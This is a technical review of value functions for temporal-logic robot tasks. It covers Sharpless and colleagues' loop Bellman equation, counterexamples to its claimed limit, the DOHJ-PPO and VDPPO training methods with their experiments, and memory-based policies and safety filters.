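The proceedings version of the paper by Sharpless and colleagues assumes finitely many states, so its use of the procedure is sound. They computed the values of repeated tasks in small grid worlds using a finite number of rounds, but they consider the procedure impractical for large state spaces because every round requires another complete solution.

### Several places to revisit

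Suppose the robot has J goals to revisit forever, with scores r₁ to r_J. Let q be the lowest of all the safety scores at each state. Sharpless and colleagues arrange the tasks in a loop, in which task 1 follows task J:

Vᵢ = V[q U min{rᵢ, Vᵢ₊₁+}]

Vᵢ is the value of the whole repeated task when the robot heads for goal i next. In the correct solution, the J values are equal to one another at every state. The loop can visit the goals in any order, because a trajectory that visits every goal infinitely often always has a later visit to whichever goal comes next. The round-by-round procedure works here too, with each round adding one more visit along the loop.

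To avoid solving rounds, Sharpless and colleagues propose the reach-avoid-loop Bellman equation, or loop equation for short:

Vᵢ = (1 − γ)·min{rᵢ, q} + γ·min{ q, max{ min{rᵢ, Vᵢ₊₁+}, Vᵢ+ } }

Sharpless and colleagues published this version at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. The preprint uses the same equation with slightly different scores, which suit the non-matching "until". It lowers rᵢ and qᵢ wherever the next task's goal score and safety score are both low. When the safety conditions never bind, the two versions are identical.

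The earlier proof that the update is a contraction extends to J functions at once. Suppose two sets of guesses differ by at most d at every state and for every task. After the update they differ by at most γd, because the first term is the same for both sets, the maxima and minima cannot widen the gap, and the factor γ shrinks it. The loop equation therefore has exactly one solution. The preprint's proof includes an unnecessary factor L for how steeply the functions vary, which would break the argument if γL were 1 or more.

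The first term contains only rᵢ, although the target of task i is min{rᵢ, Vᵢ₊₁+}. Sharpless and colleagues explain that using the full target would put the unknown value in both terms, so the update might not be a contraction. For example, if a robot stays in its only depot forever, with r = q = 1, the equation with the full target reduces to V = (1 − γ)V + γV for V ≤ 1, so every such V is a solution. Leaving out Vᵢ₊₁+ makes the solution unique but removes the condition that the robot can continue the task from the first term.

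### Does the solution approach the true value?

Small examples show that the solution of the loop equation does not always tend to the value of the repeated task as γ tends to 1, although both the preprint and the proceedings version state that it does.

With one task, Vᵢ₊₁ and Vᵢ are the same function, so the inner maximum is V+. If q is also high enough never to matter, the loop equation becomes

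V = (1 − γ)·r + γ·V+

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with reward (1 − γ)·r. Its solution is the discounted average of r along the best path, whereas the score of GF r is the highest value that r keeps returning to.

Suppose a robot has no choice but to alternate between a depot, with r = 1, and a street, with r = −1. Write a for the value in the depot and b for the value in the street. Then

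a = (1 − γ) + γb

b = −(1 − γ) + γa

and substituting the second equation into the first gives a = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) and b = −a. Both tend to 0 as γ tends to 1, while the true value is 1 in both places. If the robot instead follows a cycle of ten states with one depot, r averages (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, and the value tends to −0.8 at every state. The robot returns to the depot forever, yet the loop equation gives a negative value, which indicates that the task is impossible.

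The failure can also occur with more than one task. One example is a forced cycle of four states, with goal 1 at the first state and goal 2 at the third. Each goal scores 1 at its own state and −1 elsewhere. At goal 1, the inner maximum selects the switch to task 2, whose goal is then one step away. By symmetry, a and b satisfy the same two equations as before, so the values again tend to 0 instead of 1.

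With two tasks, the equation can also err in the dangerous direction. Suppose a robot is stuck at goal 1 forever, where r₁ = 1 and r₂ = −1. It never visits goal 2, so the true value is −1. The loop equation gives

V₁ = (1 − γ) + γ·max{min{1, V₂}, V₁}

V₂ = −(1 − γ) + γ·max{min{−1, V₁}, V₂}

and its only solution is V₁ = 1 and V₂ = −1, for every γ. The equation for task 1 rewards the robot for staying at goal 1.

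| System | Tasks | True value | Loop equation, γ = 0.99 | Limit as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-state cycle, at the depot | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| ten-state cycle, at the depot | 1 | 1 | −0.791 | −0.8 |
| four-state cycle, V₁ at goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| stuck at goal 1, V₁ | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last example, we can detect the error because V₁ and V₂ differ when they should be equal. But comparing them does not always help. When the robot is at a fork between two one-step corridors, each ending in a different goal that it cannot leave, V₁ and V₂ both equal 2γ − 1. Both values tend to 1 as γ tends to 1, although the robot can reach only one of the goals.

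### Where the proof breaks

To establish the limit, the preprint by Sharpless and colleagues treats each of the J equations as a special case of Hsu and colleagues' theorem that the discounted reach-avoid value tends to the true one. A later draft repeats this step. But the theorem assumes that the functions r and q are fixed, whereas in the loop equation the target of task i contains Vᵢ₊₁, which changes with γ. With a single task, the target contains the same value whose limit is to be proved.

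The round-by-round procedure shows why this matters. Suppose an engineer solves each round on the ten-state cycle with the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues, using the full target. After the first visit, every further visit is ten steps after the previous one, and nine of these steps are outside the depot. The value at the depot after k rounds is

2γ^(9(k − 1)) − 1

For a fixed number of rounds, this value tends to 1 as γ tends to 1, consistent with the theorem. For a fixed γ, it tends to −1 as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.99, it is still positive after eight rounds but negative after nine. The order of the two limits matters because each trip lowers the value slightly and a task that never ends has infinitely many trips.

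The proof has a second gap. Even if V₂ did not depend on γ, the equation for V₁ would differ from the one Hsu and colleagues studied, because its first term contains r₁ instead of the full target. For the robot stuck at goal 1, the full target is min{1, −1} = −1, so their equation would correctly give −1.

The recursion and the round-by-round procedure for finitely many states are unaffected. Because m + 1 rounds are enough, discounted rounds are also more useful than their limit suggests. The ten-state cycle has only one depot state, so two rounds determine whether the task is possible, and with γ = 0.99 the value after two rounds is 0.83. With the sign-preserving discount of Li, Gong and Herbert, the value at the depot after k rounds is at least γ^(10(k − 1)), which is positive for every k.

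### Good behaviour from a wrong value

A controller can choose good actions even when the values have the wrong sign, as long as better plans have higher values. With one task, scores of 1 and −1 and no binding safety condition, the loop equation ranks plans by how often they visit the depot. A plan that returns forever has a higher long-run average than one that stops returning, whose average is exactly −1. If γ is close enough to 1, the best plan therefore returns forever, and short loops rank above long ones. Sharpless and colleagues observe this in a grid world, where the discounted solution produces a path with a shorter loop than the exact solution does.

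The ranking can be wrong when scores have more than two levels. Suppose the robot can either wait forever at a locked side door with r = −0.1, or drive around the ten-state cycle with r = 1 at the depot and −1 elsewhere. Waiting averages −0.1 and driving averages −0.8, so the loop equation ranks waiting higher even though it never satisfies the task. Raising the depot's score to 10 would raise the cycle's average to 0.1, provided that safe states also score at least 10, since q caps r. To choose such a score, an engineer would have to know roughly how long the loops are.

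A robot with several tasks can get trapped at one goal and be unable to reach the next. Suppose the robot can achieve goal 1 in either of two separate rooms. From one it can continue to goal 2, but the other has no way out. V₁ is 1 in both rooms, so a robot that follows V₁ goes to whichever is closer. If that is the room with no way out, switching to task 2 on arrival does not help. The Delivery experiment with drones avoids part of this problem, because a drone's delivery target moves after each visit, so the drone cannot keep scoring by staying there.

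### Counting visits or counting steps

Automaton methods had the same problem earlier. With one task and scores of 1 and −1, the value from the loop equation equals 2S − 1, where S is the discounted sum that the 2019 version of LCRL would give for a reward of 1 − γ per visit. For a policy that visits an accepting state every tenth step, S was about 0.105, so the value is 2 × 0.105 − 1 = −0.79. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) lists such schemes, which use a constant reward and a constant discount factor, among those with flaws.

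The second discount factor of Bozkurt and colleagues avoids this if the other factor is 1, because the steps between visits are then not discounted. The loop equation discounts every step, so it has no equivalent option.

Without a discount between visits, however, the equation has multiple solutions, as Xuan and colleagues found. The usual convergence proof also fails, because it needs a discount at every update. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* studies this case for a fixed policy. Xuan and colleagues' condition for a single solution is that the value is 0 in every rejecting trap, and the paper shows that this condition holds at every step of the iteration.

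Unlike the automaton methods, the round-by-round procedure gives a safety margin, but only for deterministic systems. It also requires solving a separate reach-avoid problem for every round.

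## Training one policy on the whole graph

On a small grid, a program can solve the values in a value graph one after another. Larger systems require neural networks to approximate the values, and fully training a separate set of networks for each value would take a very long time on a large graph. Two algorithms published in 2026 train all the values at the same time. DOHJ-PPO (dual-objective Hamilton–Jacobi PPO) handles pairs of requirements, and VDPPO (value-decomposition PPO) handles whole graphs.

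### PPO with a different Bellman equation

Both algorithms modify proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO trains two neural networks. The actor gives the probability of each action in the current state, and the critic estimates the value of that state. In each round, PPO runs the current actor in many copies of a simulator and computes an advantage for every action taken, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic's estimate. It then updates the actor to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because data collected with one policy can be misleading about a very different policy, PPO limits how far each round can move the actor. With a clip ratio of 0.2, which DOHJ-PPO uses, if an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.5,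 raising it above 0.6 doesn't improve PPO's objective any further. After several passes over the batch, PPO discards it and collects a new one.

Ordinary PPO computes the advantage from a sum of rewards. The two algorithms compute it from the equations for best and worst moments instead. Suppose a robot is outside its goal, with r = −1, q = 1 and γ = 0.99. The critic estimates 0.2 for the present state and 0.5 for the next one. The discounted reach-avoid equation then gives

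0.01·(−1) + 0.99·min{1, max{−1, 0.5}} = 0.485

so the action has an advantage of 0.485 − 0.2 = 0.285. Like the method of So and colleagues, DOHJ-PPO also averages over different numbers of observed steps, giving each extra step 5% less weight.

PPO needs an actor that chooses actions at random, because otherwise it would never discover better ones. Sharpless and colleagues therefore average the reach-avoid equation over the actor's choices. They prove that, in a deterministic system, the resulting value of a random policy never exceeds the best discounted value, and that some policy attains it, so searching for the policy with the highest value is a sound way to find the best discounted value. The proof does not cover systems with random dynamics.

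### DOHJ-PPO: separate networks with linked starting states

DOHJ-PPO solves the two problems for which Sharpless and colleagues first found exact decompositions: reaching a goal and staying safe forever, and reaching two goals in either order. It uses a separate actor and critic for each value. The first problem needs two actor-critic pairs, one for the avoid value and one for the full task. The second needs three, one for each single goal and one for the full task.

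For "reach the goal and always stay safe", each round of training works as follows:

1. The actor for the full task runs in the simulator.
2. At every state it visits, the current avoid critic supplies an estimate of the avoid value A, and the algorithm computes the target min{r, A}.
3. The algorithm updates the full task's critic and actor, using the reach-avoid equation with this target.
4. The avoid actor starts its own episodes from states that the full task has just visited, and the algorithm updates the avoid networks with the avoid equation.

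The avoid critic's estimates are poor at first, so the full task starts with an inaccurate target that improves as the critic learns. Sharpless and colleagues do not guarantee that this process converges and leave that question to future work.

Without the starting states in step 4, called coupled resets, DOHJ-PPO did no better than standard constrained methods. Suppose a jet has to fly through a target near the end of a corridor without hitting the wall behind it. An avoid policy that trains alone can learn to circle safely in the middle of the corridor. Its critic then gets no training data from states where the jet is flying fast towards the wall, but the full task needs the avoid value at those states.

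DOHJ-PPO also compromises by discounting, though it raises γ steadily during training, from 0.995 to 0.999 or 0.9995. On the chain with scores of 1 and −1 from the section on discounting, the value has the right sign at distances of up to 138 steps with the initial γ, and up to 692 or 1,385 steps with the final one.

### Tests with two requirements

Sharpless and colleagues first used deep Q-learning to check the decompositions on a small grid, where the robot drifts upwards and can only steer. A robot trained on the ordinary reach-avoid value reached the goal but could end up where it could not avoid a later crash. With the new target, it reached the goal and stayed safe. They then tested DOHJ-PPO on four simulated machines, training it for 50 to 150 million steps per task.

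| Machine | Reach a goal and always stay safe | Reach two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | pass under a ceiling and bring the head to a point without diving or falling | bring the head to two points by hopping forwards and backwards |
| F16 (fighter jet) | fly through a target area, then turn before the wall behind it | fly through a high and a low target |
| SafetyGym (point robot) | reach the centre of a walled square with eight obstacles | reach two opposite corners |
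| HalfCheetah (running robot) | jump over an obstacle to the goal without hitting a second obstacle behind it | run to a point ahead and a point behind |

They compared DOHJ-PPO with ten other methods across 1,000 test trajectories: four constrained methods, three that used earlier reach or reach-avoid values (including RESPO and RC-PPO), and three from work on temporal logic and on multiple objectives. DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate in every task, and its lead grew as the machines became harder to control. It generally needed the fewest steps to succeed. Most of the other methods often met one of the two requirements, but few often met both.

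The comparison favours DOHJ-PPO in one respect, because most of the other methods were designed for different objectives. For instance, the reach-avoid method of Hsu and colleagues ignores everything that happens after arrival, so later crashes are predictable. For two goals, Sharpless and colleagues tried three versions of constrained PPO. The version that used the lower of the two goal scores in both its objective and its constraint did worst by far, and the version that used their sum in both did best. The sum constraint required only that the best scores on the two goals add up to at least 0, so a robot can satisfy it with scores of 3 and −2 without reaching the second goal.

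D-STL, a simple temporal-logic baseline for two goals, learns a separate reach value for each goal and heads first for the one with the lower value. This order can be wrong, for example when the goal with the lower value is at the end of a one-way corridor and the robot should visit the other goal first. DOHJ-PPO's target compares the two orders, so DOHJ-PPO can learn which goal to visit first. None of the ten methods tested was an automaton method such as LCRL, so these tests don't show how DOHJ-PPO compares with a learner that tracks its progress explicitly.

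### How much noise the method tolerates

The decompositions are exact only for deterministic systems. To test how much this matters, Sharpless and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 to the velocities of HalfCheetah's body and joints. They compared DOHJ-PPO with the three best alternatives for each task, using 256 trajectories.

In the task with a goal and obstacles, DOHJ-PPO's peak success rate was 8% to 22% above the next-best method's at noise levels up to the middle one. At the highest level, all the methods did equally badly. With two goals, DOHJ-PPO led by more than 30% at every level except the middle one, where it led by more than 15%. D-STL learned faster in this task, but DOHJ-PPO's best result was twice D-STL's in three of the four settings, including one without noise.

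These figures come from the best of three training runs for each method, which favours methods whose results vary more between runs. If a method's success rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across runs, the best of three is on average 8.5 points above its true average, compared with 1.7 points for a standard deviation of 2. Unstable training could therefore explain part of an 8% lead, but a 30% lead is much harder to explain this way.

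The results suggest that the equations remain useful with moderate noise. They don't show that the learned values are accurate, because a policy can succeed even when its critic's estimate of the probability of success is wrong.

### VDPPO: one actor and one critic for every value

Training a separate actor and critic for each value becomes impractical for long specifications. A task with five goals in any order and a permanent safety condition has 32 values, so it would need 64 networks. With ten goals, it would need 2,048. VDPPO, which Sharpless and colleagues presented at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026, uses one actor and one critic for the whole graph. Both networks receive the robot's state and a label that identifies one of the values. The label is a list of zeros with a single one, so in a graph with four values, (0, 0, 1, 0) stands for the third.

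Training works as follows:

1. The tool valtr turns the specification into a value graph.
2. VDPPO runs episodes for every value in the graph, giving the actor the matching label.
3. At each visited state, it asks the critic for the values on which the present one depends, and uses them to compute the target.
4. It computes advantages with the avoid, reach-avoid or loop equation, depending on the type of value.
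5. It updates the shared actor and critic on batches that mix all the labels.

The graph for the specification "reach a, reach b, and never touch the wall" contains the avoid value, a value for each remaining goal, and the value of the full task. If the robot enters a, where the goal score is 1, and the critic estimates 0.4 for reaching b safely from there, the arrival counts as min{1, 0.4} = 0.4 for the full task. If the robot gets better at reaching b and the estimate rises to 0.7, the same arrival counts as 0.7. The full task's values therefore improve before the robot has completed the task in one attempt.

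When VDPPO carries out a task, it starts with the label for the full specification and switches to another label when the robot has met the corresponding part. Deciding exactly when to switch requires additional theory.

In the appendix to the February preprint, Sharpless and colleagues do not list coupled resets among VDPPO's changes to PPO or explain how they choose the starting states for each value's episodes. The choice of starting states is important for reproducing the results, given how much these states mattered for DOHJ-PPO.

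### What parameter sharing changes

Sharing networks could help because many parts of a task require similar skills, such as reaching a goal on the left and reaching one on the right. It could also hurt because the same few layers have to represent many different values.

The earlier *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) splits a task by the states of its automaton and trains a separate actor and critic for each state. The robot switches between these networks as the automaton changes state. To limit the number of networks, the method bases the split on a smaller automaton than the one it uses for the rewards.

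Sharpless and colleagues tested VDPPO with shared and separate networks of different depths. Sharing only the critic lowered the success rate, while sharing only the actor raised it. Sharing both gave almost the same success rate as separate networks, but training was nearly N times faster for a graph with N values.

Sharing does not remove the exponential growth, however, because VDPPO still has to run episodes for every value. If the total amount of experience stays fixed, each value in a graph of 1,024 gets less than a thousandth of it on average, although the network may transfer some of what it learns between similar values.

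### More goals, longer sequences, more robots

The first VDPPO tests used a simple simulated vehicle that moves in a plane among buildings. Because it is easy to control, the difficulty comes mainly from the specification. In the February preprint, Sharpless and colleagues compared VDPPO with two other methods:

- **LCRL** gives the learner the state of an automaton, as described earlier. Sharpless and colleagues built their version on PPO, with the same settings as VDPPO.
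- **TL-MPPI** has no learned policy. It generates 1,000 random variations of a plan, scores each with the robustness score, and shifts the plan towards the better ones. After 20 such rounds, the robot follows the result.

The conference version adds PPO with the robustness score as its reward, and PPO with a network that remembers earlier observations. Sharpless and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested it from 256 starting states.

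All the methods could reach a single goal. Every method got worse as the number of goals to be reached in any order grew, but VDPPO still performed best, and the methods with neither a value graph nor an automaton performed worst. Neither structure avoids exponential growth in this test.

The difference was much larger when the goals had to be reached in a fixed order. With five goals, LCRL and TL-MPPI succeeded in at most 40% of the tests. In the conference version, Sharpless and colleagues report that VDPPO reliably completed sequences of up to 128 goals.

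This gap is probably due to LCRL's reward, which depends on reaching an accepting state. A robot exploring at random hardly ever completes a long sequence. VDPPO avoids this problem because it practises every stage and updates each stage's value separately. The size of the automaton can't explain the gap, because an automaton for 128 goals in a fixed order and a safety condition needs only about 130 states, and the value graph needs about as many values.

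A more basic limitation of TL-MPPI is that its plans cover only 100 steps, so none of them can complete a task whose sequence takes longer.

The result for 128 goals also depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose each goal is 20 steps from the previous one and scores are 1 or −1. After the first goal, 2,540 steps remain. With γ = 0.999, reaching the first goal is worth −0.84, compared with −1 for not reaching it. With γ = 0.99, the difference is about 0.00000000002, which is too small for a network to learn. A sequence this long therefore needs short distances between goals or a discount factor very close to 1.

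The preprint also increases the numbers of vehicles and goals together. Each extra vehicle adds actions to explore. All the methods got worse, but VDPPO declined least and was the only one to solve the task with five vehicles.

Three seeds leave a lot of uncertainty about the smaller differences. If three runs' success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for their average extends about 25 points in each direction. Testing from 256 starting states makes each run's success rate more precise but does not reduce the variation between runs. The gap between 5 and 128 goals is far too large to come from this variation.

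LCRL and VDPPO may also have used different amounts of simulated experience. They trained for the same number of updates, but VDPPO runs episodes for every value in the graph.

### Herding, deliveries and a robot arm

Three harder simulations test whether the method also works when control itself is difficult. Sharpless and colleagues report that VDPPO had the highest success rate by a significant margin in all three:

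| Task | State variables | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | 30 | two herders drive other robots through a narrow gap and keep them at a target, without collisions |
| Delivery | 18 | two fast robots keep visiting their delivery targets and a slower supply robot, without collisions |
| Manipulator | 39 | a robot arm puts a cube into a drawer and eventually keeps the drawer closed |

In the first two tasks, the other methods tended to be too cautious. On the robot arm, they handled the early part of the task better but had trouble completing the sequence.

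These tests last a finite time, while parts of the specifications concern infinite time. A robot that makes ten deliveries and then gets stuck violates "always eventually deliver", but a test that ends after the tenth delivery cannot detect this. A high success rate in Delivery is also weak evidence that the values are correct, because VDPPO trains most of this task with the loop equation, which can produce good behaviour from values with the wrong sign.

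Some manual design also remains. For tasks that the robot rarely completes, Sharpless and colleagues replaced the usual conditions, which take only two values, with scores that vary with the state. These scores don't change the requirement, but they can affect how quickly the robot learns.

Herding and Delivery were also tested on real robots, with small Crazyflie drones and a four-legged Unitree Go2. In Herding, one drone and the Go2 had to drive three other drones, the "sheep", through a gap. The sheep followed a fixed rule of moving away from anything that came close. The herding drone and the Go2 divided the labour in a way nobody had programmed. The drone flew through the gap to collect the sheep while the slower Go2 waited on the other side. When the sheep arrived, the Go2 first made room and then moved to stop them from spreading out.

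In Delivery, each of two drones had a target that jumped to a random place after every visit. The drones also had to keep returning to the Go2 for supplies. Obstacles confined the Go2 to a central area where the drones were not allowed to fly, so the drones could meet it only at the edge of that area. The Go2 learned to move towards whichever drone would need it next, and the team made its deliveries without crashing.

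These trials show that the policies can work outside a simulator under favourable conditions. An external tracking system measured every robot's position and one laptop chose the actions for the whole team, so the robots didn't have to interpret camera images or act on incomplete information. Sharpless and colleagues describe the trials through photographs and observed behaviour, which aren't enough to estimate how often the policies fail.

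### Which comparisons are missing

The strongest result, the sequence of 128 goals, shows that training on parts of a task works far better than waiting for a complete success, but not that the parts have to come from a value graph. An automaton also identifies the stages of a task, and several methods use it to guide learning. The method from 2021 trains separate networks for the stages, reward machines can reward intermediate progress, and GenZ-LTL trains on one subgoal at a time. The VDPPO experiments include none of these methods. Comparing VDPPO with them would help separate the benefit of the new Bellman equations from the benefit of splitting the task.

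Another natural alternative is TGPO (Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization), which Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) designed for specifications with time windows. TGPO splits a specification into subgoals and proposes a time for each. It then trains a policy, given these times as input, to reach the subgoals in sequence, with a reward for progress within each stage. To find feasible times, TGPO samples schedules and uses its critic to focus on promising ones. During execution, it also compares several schedules and follows the best. On average, its success rate was 31.6% higher than the best competing method's, with especially large gains on long tasks and systems with many state variables.

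Sharpless and colleagues, whose coauthor Fan also worked on TGPO, cite TGPO as an effective way to learn from a split task but did not include it in their experiments. Although TGPO is designed for tasks with deadlines and VDPPO for tasks without them, the two could be compared on the finite tests that VDPPO already uses. An ordered sequence of goals would be a good test because TGPO also trains on subgoals, so it doesn't depend on completing the whole sequence by luck.

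A comparison on randomly generated specifications would also be useful, because DOHJ-PPO and VDPPO were tested on specifications that their developers chose. Most of these consist of goals to reach or revisit and hazards to avoid, which suit the decomposition theorems. Follow-up work from the summer of 2026 has concentrated on theory. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) extends the results for two requirements to problems with an opponent and applies them to drug dosing, while Hirsch and colleagues extend the underlying reachability theory to tasks with fixed times.

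## From a correct value to correct behaviour

After a solver has computed the exact value of a specification, a controller still has to turn this value into actions, usually by comparing Q values. The Q value of an action is the best score the robot can still achieve after taking it, and a greedy policy always takes an action with the highest Q value. Greedy policies are optimal for discounted sums of rewards, but with best-moment scores they may never complete the task.

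### Waiting forever

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* demonstrates this with a robot and two rooms, 0 and 1. At each step the robot chooses which room to be in next, and its task is to reach room 1 eventually. Let r be 1 in room 1 and −1 in room 0. From room 0, moving to room 1 has a Q value of 1. Staying also has a Q value of 1, because the robot can still move at the next step. The choice is the same at every step, so a greedy policy may stay in room 0 forever and score −1. The value was correct throughout, because the robot could have moved to room 1 at any step.

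"Always q" does not have this problem. A greedy policy keeps the avoid value from falling, and q is never below that value, so the robot gets the best possible score by following the greedy policy. But the problem also affects "always eventually r", where the robot can put off each visit.

For a single goal, discounting removes the fault because nearer states then score higher. In Hsu and colleagues' equation with γ = 0.99, moving has a Q value of 0.98 and staying has 0.96. The sign-preserving equation V = min{q, max{r, γV+}} shows why this works in general. Where r is negative and V is positive, V is at most γV+, so the best successor's value, V+, is at least V/γ. A greedy robot's value therefore grows by at least 1% per step until it enters the goal. Since the value cannot exceed the highest score, the robot must arrive in finite time.

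Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the distortion that discounting causes at distant states, but it also brings the value of waiting closer to the value of moving. One step from the goal, the Q values of these two actions under the equation of Hsu and colleagues differ by 0.02 at γ = 0.99, but only by 0.000002 at γ = 0.999999, the discount factor at which several of their training runs end. The second difference is smaller than a network's ordinary errors, so the learned Q values cannot reliably rank the two actions.

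Li, Gong and Herbert described the same fault in 2025. They work in continuous time and do not guarantee that a controller following the gradient of their discounted value will reach the target. They compute a separate value for each time limit and steer using the value for the shortest limit within which the robot can still succeed. This requires a stored value for every time step until arrival, but with a strong discount the solver can stop before it has computed them all. In one example, a point needs up to 50 time steps to reach its target. With discount rates of 0.5 and 1, the solver ran for 78 and 85 steps before the values stopped changing, but with rates of 10 and 100 it stopped after 28 and 6, too early to provide a controller for the whole trip.

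### When the right action depends on the past

A second problem, which discounting does not solve, is that the policy may need memory. Suppose three cells lie in a row, and the robot has to visit both goal 1 in the left cell and goal 2 in the right cell. A policy that sees only the present cell always makes the same choice in the middle. If that choice is left, the robot goes left again whenever it returns to the middle, and it never reaches goal 2.

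A policy that chose at random in the middle cell would eventually visit both goals. But randomness can't replace memory in another example from Sharpless and colleagues, where a robot has to reach a target and stay as safe as possible. The robot is at a junction where one way leads over a traffic cone to the target and the other leads to clear ground. Suppose r is 3 at the target and −1 elsewhere, and q is 1 at the cone and 2 elsewhere. The robot may have started at the target and reached the junction by a one-way track.

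| Start | Score if it crosses the cone | Score if it turns to clear ground |
|---|---|---|
| at the junction | 1 | −1 |
| at the target | 1 | 2 |

At the junction, a robot should cross the cone if it has not yet been to the target and turn away if it has. The present state is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to determine the correct action.

The remedy from 2025 adds two numbers to the state. For "eventually r and always q", these are the best r and the worst q so far. For two goals, they are the best score so far on each. Sharpless and colleagues prove that the best policy using these numbers scores as high as the best possible sequence of actions, so more information about the past could not improve it.

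The proof also constructs such a policy. For two goals, the robot follows the policy for the full task until its best score so far on one of the goals is at least the value of the full task at its current state. It then heads for the goal on which its best score so far is lower. In the row of three cells, the full task has value 1 everywhere. If the robot goes left first, its score on goal 1 reaches 1, so from then on it heads for goal 2 and goes right when it returns to the middle. The policies for the single goals always take the first action of a plan that reaches the best achievable score in the fewest steps, which rules out endless waiting.

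With N goals and yes-or-no scores, this memory can take 2^N values, the same number as the sets of visited goals that an automaton records. However, the theorem covers only the two pairs of requirements, and So and colleagues consider the method hard to extend to longer formulas, especially ones with tasks that repeat forever.

### Aiming for the earliest witness

The 2026 construction by So and colleagues solves both problems together. It uses the witness time, which is the first time a trajectory reaches its score for an "until" formula. In the five-step trajectory scored by hand earlier, "q until r" reaches its score of 1 at time 2, so the witness time is 2. From each state, the policy follows a best-scoring trajectory with the earliest witness time. In room 0, moving at once gives a witness time of 1 and waiting one step gives 2, so the robot moves at once.

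To find such a trajectory, So and colleagues add a countdown timer, which turns "reach r" into "reach r within n steps". They choose the smallest n for which the time-limited task has the same value as the unlimited one. Value iteration from the correct starting guess already provides this n, because the value after k sweeps is the best score achievable within k steps. For each state, a program can store the best action from the sweep in which the value first reached its final level. In room 0, moving raises the value from −1 to 1 in the first sweep, so the program stores "move". Staying also scores 1 from the second sweep on, but the stored action does not change. A learner that keeps only the final values has no record of which action reached them first.

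Once the robot reaches the witness time, it switches to the policy for the rest of the specification, which works in the same way. The robot's memory mainly records which policy it is following. VDPPO's switch from one label to the next serves the same purpose. When the robot must revisit goals forever, the policy cycles through them in a fixed order.

The robot does not have to compute the witness time to know when to switch. Write r̃ for the target, which includes the value of the remaining task. Under the matching convention, counting the arrival now is worth min{q, r̃} and moving on is worth min{q, V+}. The robot switches as soon as the first is at least as large as the second. In the row of three cells, with no safety condition, this works as follows:

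1. In the middle cell, r̃ = −1 and V+ = 1, so the robot moves on. Both ends are one step away, and it happens to go left.
2. In the left cell, r̃ is the smaller of r₁ = 1 and the value of reaching goal 2, which is also 1. Since V+ = 1 too, the robot switches to the policy for "eventually r₂".
3. Back in the middle, the target is now r₂ = −1 and V+ = 1, so the robot moves on. Only the right cell gives a witness time of 1, so this time it goes right.

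So and colleagues also give a version of the test that takes the worst q so far into account. The two versions can switch at different moments. Suppose a robot moves through five states in order and then stays in the last one:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| target r̃ | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| arrive now, judged from the present state | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
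| move on, judged from the present state | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| arrive now, with the worst q so far | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| move on, with the worst q so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The version with history switches in state 2 because the robot's margin was only 1 at the start, so a better arrival later cannot raise its total score. The version without history doesn't account for that early margin and continues to state 4, where the target is worth 3. Both get a total score of 1. The first finishes this part of the task sooner but has to store a number, while the second only has to store whether it has switched.

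The resulting policies are optimal after any history, including one in which another controller chose the actions. This guarantee is stronger than the one from 2025, which covers only a robot that has followed the policy from the start. Optimality and the existence of a witness time both depend on the basic conditions taking finitely many values. If they can take infinitely many, the construction still gives policies whose scores are as close to the best as desired.

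### Which formulas the construction covers

So and colleagues define the covered formulas step by step. The starting points are conditions on the present state, "always p", and "always" applied to one or more tasks of the form "pᵢ until rᵢ", where p, pᵢ and rᵢ are conditions on the present state. If φ and ψ are covered, so are

- p U φ
- X φ
- p ∧ φ
- φ ∨ ψ

The list has no general rule for "and", but a specification can often be rewritten so that it doesn't need one. This works for every specification in the three-part theorem, which covers combinations of one-time tasks, repeated tasks and a permanent safety condition.

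As an example outside the list, So and colleagues give

G(p₁ ∨ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃))

If p₁ means "no parcel is waiting", p₂ "at the depot" and p₃ "at the customer", then whenever a parcel is waiting, the robot must still visit the depot and afterwards the customer. The formula does not fit the list as written, because "always" encloses one "eventually" inside another. So and colleagues state that no equivalent formula fits either, but there is one. A trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when at least one of these holds:

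- p₁ always holds.
- p₂ and p₃ both hold infinitely often.
- At some moment p₂ holds, p₃ holds then or later, and p₁ holds at every step after that moment.

This follows from counting the depot visits that have a customer visit at the same time or later. If there are none, the first case holds, and if there are infinitely many, the second does. Otherwise, the last such depot visit is the moment in the third case. With small rewrites, each case fits the list, so we can join them with "or".

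Some formulas fall outside the covered class even after rewriting, such as "the gate is never open two steps in a row", or G(closed ∨ X closed). Every covered formula eventually reduces to conditions that must always hold or must hold infinitely often, and neither kind depends on the order of the steps. A gate that alternates between open and closed satisfies the requirement, and one that repeats "open, open, closed" violates it, but no covered formula can distinguish the two patterns once only such conditions remain. Adding the gate's previous position to the state, however, turns the requirement into an ordinary "always" condition.

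### Filtering another controller

Sometimes an engineer already has a controller, perhaps learned or human, and only wants to prevent it from making the task impossible. A safety filter does this while overriding as few actions as possible. In the standard version, described in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), the sign of the avoid value shows whether a state is safe, and a safety controller takes over whenever the system is about to leave the safe set.

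So and colleagues extend the filter to whole specifications. Their Q value is the best score the robot can still get on the entire specification after a given history and action. The filter allows an action if its Q value is at least 0 and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q value. A task that is achievable at the start therefore remains achievable after every step, whatever actions the other controller outputs.

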